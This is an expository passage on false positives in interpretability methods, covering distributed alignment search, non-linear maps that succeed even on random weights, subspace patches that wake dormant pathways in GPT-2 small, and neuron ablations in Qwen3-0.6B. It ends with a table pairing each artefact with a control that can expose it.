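Some tests start from an algorithm and look for its variables inside a network. Suppose the algorithm for IOI has a single variable, which records whether the second person named is also the giver. For "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the value is yes, so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Juana". If an experimenter overwrites the variable with its value from a sentence where the first person gives, the algorithm outputs "Kristi".

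The experimenter then makes the corresponding swap in the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. A score of 100% means the network responds to every tested swap as if it contained the variable.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually train a map $\phi$ that rearranges the network's internal vector $h$ and puts the variable in a few coordinates. The swap becomes

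$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{other}})_{V},\ \phi(h_{\text{original}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

where $V$ is the set of coordinates for the variable. In distributed alignment search, or DAS, gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ to make the swaps succeed. The map is normally linear, but nothing in the definition requires it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tried more flexible maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. When the map was an eight-layer neural network, accuracy was perfect at every model size, even with random Pythia weights. The scores came from held-out examples, so the maps hadn't just memorised the training pairs. A model with random weights can't do IOI, so the perfect score can't be evidence of a mechanism for it.

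They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. The main assumptions are that the network keeps different inputs distinct in every layer and that some internal vector can produce each possible output. A map with no limit on its complexity can then recover the whole input from one vector and select another that produces the desired answer. The proof shows only that such a map exists, and it assumes that the network can do the task. But in their experiments, they found maps by training, even for networks that fail at IOI.

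Linear maps, by contrast, approached perfect accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model only late in training, roughly when the model learned the task. This difference is good evidence that the trained model makes the variable available in a simple form. It is also a reason to report any accuracy next to that of the same kind of map on random weights.

But a linear map is a fair test only if models store such variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, though some have been found in small recurrent networks. If large models have them too, linear maps will miss them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

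This objection applies in a weaker form to searches that train a mask over edges, because suitable masks can make even randomly weighted networks perform a task. It doesn't apply directly to Wang and colleagues' ablations, which involve no trained map.

Mueller and colleagues used linear DAS to look for the position and token signals in GPT-2 small's four S-inhibition heads. When they treated each head as a single unit, the best fit put the position signal in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token signal in head 8.10. DAS reduced the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the token. The predicted logit difference was still typically wrong by about 1.4 or 1.5, so DAS separates the two signals only partly.

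### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a linear map can produce a false positive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using the simplest case, in which the experimenter patches a single direction $v$ of a component's activation:

$$h' = h_{\text{original}} + (p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{original}})\,v$$

Here $p$ is the amount of each activation that lies along $v$. Even if the output changes as expected, the model may not store the relevant information along $v$.

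But $v$ can be a mixture of two directions with different properties. One differs between the two sentences but has no effect on anything later in the model. The other could change the output but has the same value for both sentences, so it is normally dormant. With invented numbers, and $v$ halfway between the two:

| State of the component | Disconnected direction | Dormant direction |
|---|---|---|
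| Original sentence | −1 | 0 |
| Other sentence | 1 | 0 |
| After patching the whole component | 1 | 0 |
| After patching only $v$ | 0 | 1 |

Patching the whole component doesn't change the output, because the dormant direction stays at 0. Patching only $v$ moves the dormant direction to 1, a value that neither sentence produces, and the output changes. Checking for unusually large activations wouldn't expose the problem, because the patched vector is no longer than the originals. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also points out that the edit along a direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations.

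MLP layers are especially prone to this. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues' analysis, contributes almost nothing to IOI. They found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%.

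They also used DAS to find a direction for the same information where the published circuit predicts it, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They consider the residual stream safer to search than the inside of an MLP layer. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction they validated also has a larger effect than its whole component. This mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate a direction further, but isn't enough to reject it.

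In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge one case where this could be true. If a component held two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel, patching one would reveal a real variable that patching the whole component hides. They think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that directions with this effect exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange information, and it would be odd for all those layers to hold variables that cancel perfectly.

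The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation. A direction that works through a dormant pathway is still useful for controlling a model's answers. But it doesn't explain how GPT-2 small normally finds the name, because its effect depends on a state the model doesn't normally enter. On that question, Makelov and colleagues have the better case.

### Twelve neurons with nothing to say about Paris

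Ordinary ablation can mislead in a simpler way. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to choose a country's capital from two options, and selected 12 neurons by how much zeroing them hurt its performance. Zeroing all 12 cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The drop also appeared on new questions.

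But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The activations are nearly the same for every question, so the model depends on them but doesn't use them to tell Paris from Stockholm. The X-Proportion edge behaved the same way, and this example comes from a trained language model. If Yavuz had stopped at the random-neuron control, the group would have looked like a circuit for knowledge of capitals.

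### Matching the control to the artefact

Each of these false positives survives at least one sensible check:

| Artefact | A check that it survives | A control that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Components that supply a constant | Comparison with random components | Values from other inputs to the same task |
| A trained map that does the task itself | Held-out examples | The same kind of map on random weights |
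| A patch that wakes a dormant pathway | The size of the edit | Patching the whole component, then tracing the effect |
| A search that finds faithful but wrong edges | Faithfulness | A model with a known circuit |

The controls aren't interchangeable. For example, a control that uses random weights may not expose a dormant pathway, because the model can learn a pathway that it doesn't use on the task. A component that supplies a constant is an artefact only if the claim is about how the model chooses between answers.

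Results on built models only partly carry over to trained ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are tiny and each does only one task, whereas the heads of GPT-2 small serve many. Their training probably also removes self-repair. When it replaces an assigned component, it penalises the network unless the output changes as the algorithm predicts, so a backup that restores the old answer is penalised. A method that recovers the *InterpBench* IOI circuit has therefore probably not been tested against the backup heads that make the real one hard to find.

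Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in these simple models won't give faithful results in large ones. That is reasonable to presume, but a method can also fail on simple models for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, as the tiny gradients in theirs show. Demonstrations that a kind of error is possible carry over best to other models. X-Proportion shows that the correct edges can depend on the ablation, and Yavuz's neurons show the same dependence in a model that nobody designed to have it.
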